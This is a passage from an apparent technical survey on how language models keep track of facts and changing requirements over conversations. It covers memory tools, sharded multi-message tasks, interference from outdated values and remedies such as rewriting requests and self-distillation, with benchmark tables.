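Other systems search automatically, without a request from the model. *CALMem* (2026) compares the conversation's stored messages with the current query and adds close matches to the input, skipping any that are still in the window. *LANTERN* (2026) archives messages automatically and combines two kinds of search. It was tested on 1,894 facts from 94 real conversations, after compaction had removed more than half of the specific facts. It scored 76.3%, significantly more than a system in which a language model managed the memory, and it needed no extra model calls. Automatic search can retrieve a message even when nothing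 in the window shows that it's missing, provided that the message resembles the current one. A search based on "Good, book it" could miss an earlier request to see the set menu's price, because the two have few words in common.

### Memory tools against careful notes

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, tested memory tools within a single short conversation. A user planning a trip states five constraints, such as being vegetarian, and in the sixth message asks the chatbot to list them. By then the constraints have left the chatbot's window, which holds only the last four messages. Each of four OpenAI models went through the conversation five times under each condition.

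| Model | No memory | Repeats all constraints in every reply | Memory tools | Memory tools with duplicate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The numbers are the average constraints recalled, out of five. The zeros don't measure the models' ability, since the experiment removed the answer from their input. Warning the models about the short window didn't help. The useful comparison is with the second condition, in which the instructions told the model to end every reply with a line of notes restating all constraints so far. Recall was perfect in all twenty runs, without any tools. Like the reminders in Walker's Design-World, the notes keep each fact recent by repeating it.

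The memory tools failed because the models couldn't see what they had already saved and stored the same constraint up to four times in different words. They searched once, at the end, and the search returned only eight entries. Duplicates took up several of these and pushed out other constraints. After Khan and Lipizzi added a check that silently skips a new entry if it closely resembles an old one, 18 of 20 runs were perfect. In a later repetition, GPT-5 nano did worse because in some runs it saved the facts but never searched for them.

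They argue that a store counts as "working memory" if it is fast enough for a model to consult at every step. To test the effect of speed, they had models sort security alerts, half of them repeats, while a program checked a memory before each investigation. The program had 100 milliseconds per turn for these checks. With a store on the same machine, the models repeated none of the 12 investigations. When each check had a simulated delay of 110 milliseconds, no check fit within the limit, and the models repeated 7.2 investigations on average. But a single lookup at the start of each turn worked nearly as well as the fast store, with 0.4 to 0.6 repeats. Khan developed the store they tested.

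The tools have a clearer advantage in cost. In a version with 25 user messages, both the notes and the tools with the duplicate check still recovered the constraints. The notes made the conversation 23% to 58% more expensive than having no memory, while the tools made it at most 26% more expensive. The notes added about eight tokens per fact to every reply on the one model where Khan and Lipizzi could isolate the effect. At that rate, fifty facts would add 400 tokens to each reply, as many as a whole reply in the Leeds example.

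## Lost in Conversation: one task told in one message or over several

Models can mishandle a conversation even when all of it fits in the context window. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 language models the same tasks with the requirements either all in one message or given one at a time over several messages. Scores were 39% lower on average with several messages. The longest conversations took fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000, so no message dropped out of the window.

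Laban and colleagues chose this comparison because people often start with a vague request and add details as they go, whereas most tests give all the details in the first message. Earlier tests with several messages mostly strung together small tasks that a grader could score separately, but in a sharded conversation each new message can change the whole answer.

### Cutting a task into shards

The experiment reuses existing benchmark questions. In one, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach his goal of 60 (five hours). Laban and colleagues cut the problem into five pieces, or shards. The first is only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others add one fact each: the fight is with his sister, he makes 20 an hour, he wants 60, and two melt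 every 15 minutes.

A language model first split each question into shards and rewrote each shard so that it made sense by itself. The first shard always gave the goal, and the rest had to work in any order. To check that no information had gone missing, the researchers ran each question ten times in its original form, ten times with all the shards in one message, and ten times with the later shards shuffled. They kept a question only if both shard versions scored at least 80% as high as the original. Then they reviewed every set of shards by hand.

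GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the shards and the conversation so far, and it revealed at most one shard per message, in its own words. It chose the shard that best fitted the tested model's last reply, so if the model asked how many snowballs Jay wants, it would normally be told. The tested model didn't know that the requirements would come in pieces. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the shards ran out, and its best attempt counted. This gave conversations an advantage over single messages, which allowed only one attempt.

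### Five ways to give the same information

Laban and colleagues compared five ways of delivering a task:

- Full: the original instruction in one message.
- Concat: all the shards as a list in one message.
- Sharded: one shard per message.
- Snowball: each message adds a shard and repeats all the earlier ones.
- Recap: a sharded conversation with a final message that restates every shard.

The main experiment covered Full, Concat and Sharded. For each of six tasks, the researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions and ran each one ten times per model and condition. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. The table shows the average scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test. The first four tasks are graded pass or fail, and the last two are scored for quality from 0 to 100.

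| Task | What the model writes | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A query in the language SQL | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math | The answer to a school word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary | A summary of 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

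The 39% figure is an average of relative losses like these. GPT-4.1's Database score, for example, fell by 47 points, or 51% of its original value. All 15 models did worse on every task when the requirements arrived separately. Concat scores averaged 95% of Full scores, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. Strong models lost nearly as much as weak ones, with Gemini 2.5 Pro losing 36% and Llama 3.1 8B losing 38%.

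### Aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs of the same instruction can give ten different scores, because models choose their words partly at random. Laban and colleagues therefore computed three numbers for each instruction:

average performance P = sum of the ten scores ÷ 10

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model writes a caption for the same table ten times. With the full instruction, it scores 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95, so P is 90, A is 95 and U is 10. In sharded conversations, it scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90, so P is 60, A is 90 and U is 70. The model's best captions are almost as good as before, but their quality now varies widely from one conversation to the next.

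In the actual results, aptitude fell by about 16% between Full and Sharded, from 76 points to 65, while unreliability rose by 112%, from 24 points to 50. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly keep their ability in a conversation but become much less consistent.

The measures are coarse for pass-or-fail tasks, though. A model that solves a problem in only two of ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 for it, the same as a model that always solves it. Any problem a model solves in two to eight of the ten runs gets an unreliability of 100.

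Reasoning before answering didn't help. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39% of their performance, and their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for unfounded assumptions. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, helped only with single messages. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in sharded conversations it was still 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Models' output can vary slightly even at that setting, and one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

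Larger shards didn't solve the problem either. The researchers took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into fewer, larger ones. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. Most of the increase came from the first split, but splitting the instructions further made GPT-4o even less reliable. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability did not rise steadily beyond three shards.

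Repeating the requirements helped in part. These are the averages over the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

The last message of a Snowball or Recap conversation contains every requirement, as in Concat, but the text before it differs. That earlier text lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points with Recap and 26 with Snowball. Forgetting a requirement can't easily explain these drops, since the model had just read all of them.

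### What the simulated user leaves out

Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and don't claim to measure how models behave with real people. The simulated user always states the goal first and has something to add in every message. It never loses patience or asks for the impossible, and by the last message it has supplied everything the model needs. The researchers therefore expect models to do worse in real conversations.

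That is plausible but not certain, because real users who see a wrong guess in a reply will often point it out, and the simulated user rarely did. In a manual check, the researchers judged about 98% of the inspected conversations valid, but this shows only that the simulation worked as designed.

The tasks also have checkable answers, so the results may not apply to creative writing. Splitting a task over several messages doesn't always hurt performance, either. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, neither did clearly worse than with the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences adds to a translation without changing what is already there.

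### Answering too early

In one conversation, the user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what Andrew had baked. The model made up four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and counted their calories. The user then mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and the model added them to its list as types E and F. Two messages later it was still adjusting the invented pastries. Its final answer was 45,000 calories, which covers only the muffins, while the correct total is 85,000.

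Scores were generally lower when models answered early. In Code and Math, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. In the other tasks, models nearly always answered immediately. Later attempts also grew longer, perhaps because the models were revising old answers instead of starting again. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction.

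These are correlations. The researchers didn't make models wait, and the problems on which a model answers early may differ from the rest. They did try telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, and its average rose by about one point.

The model also gave uneven weight to what it had read. In the Summary task, documents arrived in batches, and the model updated its summary after each batch. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to the newest batch, 13% to the first, and 8% each to the second and third.

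### Guessing what the user means

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misread the user. Training rewards attempting an answer over asking a string of questions, so an early guess is reasonable. The problem starts when the simulated user doesn't correct the guess and the model takes this as approval, as when Andrew's friend moves on to the cinnamon rolls without mentioning the croissant.

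They divide the writing of a reply into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(reply | conversation) = sum over possible intentions of [ P(reply | intention) × P(intention | conversation) ]

A model that solves the fully stated task is good at the first factor, so the second must be failing. Liu and colleagues add that larger models can't fix this, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information to settle what the user means. That is true of the early messages, but by the last one the user has stated every requirement, and the Concat scores show that those statements are enough.

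The comparison with memory methods is stronger evidence that remembering the facts was not the main difficulty. When tasks were told over several messages, GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.6% on the four pass-or-fail tasks. A summary of the conversation raised this to 54.7%, and Mem0, a product that stores facts and retrieves them, raised it to 56.5%. When a separate model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request, the score rose to 73.9%.

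The rewriting model followed rules drawn from earlier examples, including one to take details only from the user and ignore the chatbot's replies. The gain could therefore come from a better guess at the user's meaning, or simply from removing those replies.

### Editing the model's own replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 finished sharded conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100.

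This small gain combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points in Actions and fell by 13.3 in Code. One likely reason is that a half-finished program is useful to build on, while a premature call to a booking service is only a hindrance. In the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its replies.

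The edit also shortened the transcript. To see whether length mattered, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations used for this check, the gain was 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones.

They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction and replaced one reply at a time. After each replacement, the model rewrote all later replies, while the user's messages stayed the same. At least one replacement improved the result in 151 of the conversations (63.7%).

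That percentage overstates the effect of editing. Each conversation had about six replies that could be replaced, and because all the conversations had gone badly, some would have improved if run again without any edits. Of the individual replacements, 31.5% helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm.

Li and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replaying each one with and without replacing the model's replies. Replacing a single reply gained 8.5 points more than replaying alone, and replacing all of them gained 35.8 points more. At least for this model, its own replies caused much of the damage in conversations that had gone wrong.

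It is hard to know in advance which replies to remove, because the harmful ones weren't reliably the earliest or the latest. The replays also can't show how a user would have responded to different replies, since the user's messages were fixed.

### Newer models and changed minds

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, uses 414 of the original sharded tasks in code, databases, actions and maths, and also tests what happens when a user considers a change.

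In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the chef spends $300. In some versions, the user suggests partway through that the chef bought two bags. The right answer is $150 if the user then accepts the change and $300 if the user drops it. In another version, the user asks two questions about the number of bags without suggesting a change. Only the final reply is scored.

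| What the user does | All in one message | Over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Also asks two clarifying questions | – | 51.0% |
| Also proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Also proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

A rejected proposal thus harmed performance more than an accepted one, although it left the task unchanged. Among conversations that went wrong only after a rejection, Chen and colleagues found the rejected content in 60% of the final replies. In one of them, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each does 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then withdrew the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered that Jairus earns $8 more, but the correct difference is $6. After accepted changes, the old value appeared in 31% of the new errors. These errors are cases of interference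 between old and new values.

Accuracy fell further with repetition. Across four models, it dropped by 20.8 points after four rejected proposals in a row and by 8.1 points after four rounds of clarifying questions.

Some models were nearly as good at code over several messages as in one. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93% over several messages and 96% in one, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 95% and 98%. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in programming assistants may have helped. Claude Sonnet 5 also did well, at 88%, but fell to 58% when the user asked two clarifying questions. In the code tasks, only the required function name changes, so an otherwise correct program with the wrong name fails.

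Other recent results are much better. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations backwards from existing benchmark questions. The last message always completes the benchmark question, so the original answer key still applies. In earlier messages, the user may reveal requirements gradually, give a value and later change it, or start with a related task and switch to the benchmark one.

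When GPT-5.5 received its requirements over three messages, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 96% in maths and from 80% to 76% in database queries, but from 65% to 46% in web search. Switching tasks twice lowered accuracy more in maths and databases, to 87.5% and 65%. With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5 scored 80.5% in maths.

The maths questions in both benchmarks come from the same collection, GSM8K. Yet in Intent-Eval, just spreading the requirements over several messages lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 95% to 77%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 95% to 65%. The benchmarks tested different models, but their conversations also differed. Tack and colleagues used fewer messages and mostly fixed phrasing, while a language model wrote most of the user's messages in Intent-Eval. The loss seems to depend on the design of the conversation as much as on the model.

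### Five models with 42% on Database

In Intent-Eval's plain sharded conversations, five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 Database tasks (42.06% or 42.99%). The five include models as different as Gemma 4 26B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. With the whole request in one message, all five solved between 92% and 99%.

One possible explanation is that any competent model would solve about 45 of the tasks, and nearly every model would fail the rest because of problems with the test. For instance, the final message might leave the request unclear, or the scoring program might reject a query for returning an extra column.

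Scores above 42% are possible, though. Laban and colleagues' Database scores for sharded conversations ranged from 22% to 51%, although they counted the best attempt rather than the last. Chen and colleagues raised Gemma's score to 64% with a short round of training. The training conversations were sharded in the same way, so Gemma may have become better at following the user or learned what kind of answer this test accepts. The trained trackers for MultiWOZ had a similar advantage.

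Another result suggests more clearly that the experimental set-up affects scores. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to condense chat histories, reports that Llama 3.3 70B got 77% on sharded questions from the same database collection, compared with 35% in Laban and colleagues' experiment. Differences in prompts, question selection or scoring could all contribute, and any of them would make a score of 42% hard to interpret.

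The models may have solved different tasks even though their totals are equal. A list of the tasks that all five models failed would show whether the benchmark is responsible for this. Without that list, the Database scores are weak evidence of how well these models handle conversations, and the wider differences between models in Code and Math are more informative.

### Remedies and their gains

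The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation with one complete message. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far", and pasting the result into a new chat. For the dinner in Leeds, the message would ask for a table for five on Saturday at the Lebanese restaurant, with one vegan guest and the price shown before booking. GPT-4o scored 32 points higher on Concat than on Sharded, which suggests how much this can help. But the researchers' lists were complete and correct, and a model that has lost track of the conversation may include its own guesses in the list it writes.

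Liu and colleagues automated this step with their rewriting model. The table shows their results alongside those of two other methods. Each row comes from a different test, so gains can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Model | Over several messages | With the method | All in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Rewriting the request | GPT-5.2 | 48.5% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
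| Rewriting the request | DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.8% | 81.9% | 94.7% |
| Condensing the history | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 82.1% | – |
| Self-distillation | Four open models | 40.3% | 51.1% | 84.9% |

Rewriting gained 20 to 24 points but still left the models 13 to 19 points short of their single-message scores. It also needs an extra model call. Its rules came from a few examples of the same kinds of task, so it may work less well with the more varied requests of real users.

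A less drastic option is to keep the conversation and restate the current request at every turn. In Tack and colleagues' database test with two task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, close to its single-message score of 80%. The researchers supplied the correct request, which a real system would have to work out for itself.

Singh and colleagues' MT-OSC condenses the history in the background. After every four exchanges, a second model rewrites them as one shorter exchange, which replaces the original text in the next request. A simple program first checks how much the replies repeat one another, and skips condensing when the conversation is long and keeps returning to the same information. In conversations of ten exchanges, the method removed up to 72% of the tokens in the history.

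Accuracy on the four sharded tasks rose by 1 to 6 points, but the change in quality across all ten datasets was not statistically significant. Some of the gains are probably noise, since the Database score rose by 2.5 points although the average history there shrank only from 105 tokens to 104. The method's main benefit is therefore a shorter input at about the same quality.

When the task is to write a program, a system can test the result. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models extend 542 small programs over eight messages, each with a new requirement such as checking the input or storing earlier results. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, later changes broke something that had worked. The researchers then re-ran the earlier tests after every reply. If one failed, the system went back to the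 last working version and let the model try once more. This raised the quality of DeepSeek-V3's final programs from 75.8% to 87.9%, and of Llama 3.1 8B's from 31.6% to 47.3%.

Chen and colleagues instead trained models to follow conversations better, with a method called self-distillation. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher never changes and reads the complete, current request in one message. The student reads the whole conversation, including any rejected proposals, and writes the final answer. At each token of that answer, the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token:

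loss = average over the answer's tokens of D(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the user has rejected the change to two bags of onions and the student is about to write the number of bags. The teacher's input mentions only four bags, so the teacher gives "4" a high probability. If the student gives "2" a higher probability, training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

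Averaged over four open models and all conversation types in Intent-Eval, self-distillation raised accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 7.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers. The improvement was largest in Actions, at 21.5 points, and small in Code, where a model can follow the request perfectly and still write a faulty program.

Conversations with rejected proposals remained hard. Accuracy on them rose from 31.5% to 38.6%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B's score on maths problems of this kind fell from 38% to 23%. The method also needs a complete and correct version of each request for the teacher. The benchmark supplies one, but in natural conversations someone would first have to work out what the user finally wanted.

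## The overwritten-value test: can a model drop outdated information?

In Chen and colleagues' tests, models sometimes answered with a number that the user had already replaced. Those conversations also contained early guesses and the models' own replies, so it is hard to tell how much the outdated number itself contributed to the errors. In a simpler test, the model reads only a list in which the same few things change value repeatedly, and then must give the latest values. Psychologists have run experiments like this on people for about a century.

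### Interference in people

Proactive interference occurs when something learned earlier disrupts recall of something learned later. Someone who has moved house may write the old postcode on a form. Retroactive interference occurs when newer learning disrupts recall of something older. After a few years at the new address, the old postcode becomes hard to remember. In the classic experiment, people learn pairs of words such as "lamp–river", then new pairs with the same first words, such as "lamp–candle". Asking for the latest partner of "lamp" tests for proactive interference, and asking for the first one tests for retroactive interference.

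According to *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), new information usually interferes with old information in people more than the reverse, although long practice with the old information can reverse this. People with a larger working memory tend to resist interference better.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) cite evidence that people's recall of the latest item gets worse with the first few outdated items and then levels off. They attribute the leveling off to gating, which discards old information automatically as new information arrives, and directed forgetting, in which people deliberately drop something when told to. In Baddeley's model, the central executive handles both. But Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009), whose experiments Wang and Sun cite for gating, found that replaced items still left traces in people's memory.

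### A stream of updates

Wang and Sun illustrate their test with a patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Mixed with two other measurements, the record might look like this:

blood pressure 120; heart rate 88; blood pressure 128; oxygen 95; heart rate 92; blood pressure 125; oxygen 98; heart rate 84

The latest values are 125, 84 and 98. A model that gives 128 for the blood pressure but gets the other two right scores 67%, and its mistake is proactive interference. The change from Friday to Saturday in the Leeds conversation is the same problem with a single update.

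The test has 46 keys, which are categories such as "visual art" and "landform". Their values are words from the category, such as "moraine" and "dune". Each key receives the same number of values, from 3 to 400. The updates come in random order, but no key is updated twice in a row. The instructions name the keys before the stream starts, and the question names them again at the end. At 400 updates per key, the stream has 18,400 entries, and all but 46 are out of date. Judging by the token counts in *PI-LLM Bench*, the test's dataset page on the giantfish-fly account, the stream is roughly 100,000 tokens long.

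Wang and Sun tested about 35 models, from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and finished in May 2025. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates)

Each doubling of the number of updates therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of points. A model that scores 95% with 3 updates and loses ten points per doubling would score 25% with 384. The rate of decline differed a lot between models. At 400 updates, all but one of the models with 50 to 150 billion parameters scored zero, while the largest models still got a fair share right.

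Most wrong answers were old values. With few updates, models tended to give the value just before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back, and near the highest update counts tested, they were often either one of the first few values or a word that had never appeared in the stream.

According to the data page, people score 99% or more. They must be doing an easier version of the test or looking back at the list, because nobody could hold 46 current values in a working memory of four to seven chunks.

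### Length, window size and model size

A longer stream contains more outdated values, so either its length or those values could lower accuracy. In a control experiment, Wang and Sun kept the stream fixed at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly perfect with two keys and below 5% with all 46. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply without any change in length. But the number of outdated values per key didn't change either. Only the number of answers increased, so the experiment tests how many values a model can look up at once rather than interference from outdated values.

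Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner control in *When Context Changes*. They kept every line and value but renamed the earlier entries so that they belonged to other variables. The text stayed the same length, but the queried variable no longer had any old values. GPT-4o and open models with about 70 billion parameters answered all of these 320-line controls correctly, but made mistakes when the queried variable had 64 old values. In a similar test of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the queried variable.

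A larger context window doesn't seem to help. Wang and Sun scored each model's accuracy across the whole range of updates. Among 30 models, size class predicted the score, but context window length did not.

Chattaraj and Raj ran nearly the same test on 39 models but couldn't confirm the effect of size. Parameter count explained only 6% of the differences in how well models recalled the latest values. They suggest this is because many of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. A simpler explanation is that the parameter counts of commercial models are guesses. Their table lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, which is implausible for nano.

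They also asked for the first value of each key. Unlike people, all 39 models recalled it better than the latest value. At 300 updates, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on latest values. The gap varied widely. Out of a possible 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 on first values and 22 on latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Five models from three companies have the same first-value score of 162.5, which suggests that something other than memory, such as an output limit, decided where they failed.

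### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun tried to reproduce directed forgetting by inserting instructions late in the stream. One told the model to forget all previous updates to a given key. Others told it to pay close attention to what followed, or announced a new session. At 100 updates, the instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than ten points, and it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy. The errors also changed, with models now often giving the values that came just before the instruction.

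The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange, in which the user asks for all the current values and the assistant gives made-up answers, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. However, the model then gives less weight to everything before the break, which in the Leeds conversation would include the city and the price condition.

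Guo and colleagues found that models repeat outdated preferences less often when the user says plainly that they are outdated. In their test conversations, a user changes preferences about meals, music or learning, and in half of them mentions an old preference again near the end. After such a mention, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old preference 85% of the time and GPT-4o 19%. When the user said explicitly that the old choice was no longer current, these rates fell to 26% and zero. The 85% and 19% figures overstate the models' errors, since an unexplained late mention could reasonably mean that the user has changed back.

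Mentioning an old value did some harm to the smaller model, Qwen, even when the value was clearly labelled as old. Qwen gave the old value in 37% of cases when the labelled mention came within eight messages of the question, compared with 15% when it came much earlier. GPT-4o never gave the old value. So for a weaker model, "it's Saturday now, not Friday" may be a slightly worse reminder than "it's Saturday".

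The most effective sentence stated the current value just before the question. Across seven open models, this raised accuracy from 5–47% to 65–99%. But a program had to work out the current value first, which is the job of a dialogue state tracker.

### Updates in sequence

Wang and Sun also presented the updates grouped by key, with all the values of the first key, then all those of the second, and so on. A person with the list on paper would find this easier, because each answer is the last line of a block. Models' accuracy was almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to nearly zero. Larger models in the same family handled more updates before failing. According to the data page, most models with fewer than 600 billion parameters failed after 50 to 100 updates, in a text of at most 25,000 tokens.

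Distance is part of the reason. In random order, the latest value of a key is about 46 entries from the end on average. In sequential order, with 100 updates per key, 4,500 entries follow the first key's latest value. But distance alone can't explain a score near zero, because the model also gets the last few blocks wrong, and those are right next to the question.

Wang and Sun take the sudden drop as a sign of a hard limit on capacity. The smooth decline in random order may hide something similar. Chattaraj and Raj found that with 200 or more updates, single runs tended to score either above 85% or below 5%. The average of such runs can decline gradually even if hardly any single run does.

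### Why many old values can beat one current value

Attention offers an explanation that doesn't require the model to lose anything. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model with one attention layer, which copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose that all k old values get the same score and that the current value's score is higher by a margin m. Softmax then gives

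P(current value) = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−m))

With a margin of 3, the current value gets about twenty times the weight of any single old one. Yet its share shrinks as the old values add up:

| Old values | Chance of giving the current value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 399 | 5% |

Plotted against the logarithm of k, this curve is close to a straight line in the middle, much like Wang and Sun's results. To keep an even chance, the margin has to grow with the natural logarithm of k, from 3 for 20 old values to 6 for 399. Recency doesn't guarantee any margin, because the usual way of encoding positions doesn't always give the nearer token the higher score.

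The formula is a simplification, since models have many layers and heads, but measurements inside small open models are consistent with it. When Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B answered with an old value, a simple classifier could still read the correct one from the model's activations, assigning it an average probability of more than 80%. In Qwen, the old values' share of the attention was 19 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. Dokme and Heck had also found that models held the right booking details but didn't use them.

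Guo and colleagues then raised the attention scores of the current value's tokens at selected heads and lowered those of the old values' tokens. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 89%, and none of its correct answers became wrong. On Qwen2.5-14B, a simpler version of the method had almost no effect. Like the reminder, the method needs a program to identify the current value beforehand.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

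Guo and colleagues also tested newer models on conversations of 384 exchanges in which one item, such as a locker or a meeting room, changed 256 times. They wrote 36 of these conversations, each with a control in which the item never changed.

| Model | Correct after 256 changes | Correct without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
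| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The three strong models reasoned before they answered. In the later version of *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun report that reasoning models decline just like the others and can describe the right procedure without carrying it out. However, they asked for up to 46 values at once, and their reasoning models, all from early 2025, ran out of output space at around 100 updates. Good reasoning models no longer seem to have trouble looking up one value that has changed many times, but it is less clear whether they can do it for 46 keys at once. GPT-5 scored 99 out of 188 on latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's test.

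Current models often fail when each update depends on the one before. Guo and colleagues gave models logs of 2,048 operations that move 16 parcels among 16 slots, and asked which parcel ended up in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, gave 13 wrong answers and ran out of output space on the other nine. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents of the slots.

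These failures probably have little to do with interference. To find the parcel, a model has to follow one slot back through a long chain of moves, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. In one case Opus traced 210 moves correctly before making a mistake. If a chain has 250 moves and a model gets each one right 99.7% of the time, it gets the whole chain right only 47% of the time. Guo and colleagues note that the 13 wrong answers named earlier occupants of the slot. But with 16 parcels moving about for thousands of steps, nearly every parcel has been in nearly every slot, so almost any wrong answer would name an earlier occupant.

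Models did much better on a task closer to ordinary conversation. In one half, a user planned several projects and kept changing or withdrawing requirements, and the model had to book the cheapest suitable venue, or a venue, caterer and shuttle together. The other half was a scheduling task. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining answers were missing or badly formatted, and no readable answer relied on an outdated requirement.

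### Keeping a running total without writing it down

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which models have to use the contents of their working memory, as people do when they keep score in a card game. In one problem, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives Leo 2, then Leo loses 2 and then 3 more, so he ends up with 15 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 12. The model has to reply with the final number only.

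The 18 models got 84.9% of problems with a single update right, but only 31.7% of those with three to seven. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 10% right. When the models were told to write out their steps, accuracy on the problems with three to seven updates rose to 88.0%.

The jump from 31.7% to 88.0% combines three changes. The original test cut off replies after 16 tokens and rejected any reply that didn't contain exactly one number. The version with written steps allowed 512 tokens, took the last number as the answer and changed the instruction. Hou and colleagues' data make it possible to add the changes one at a time:

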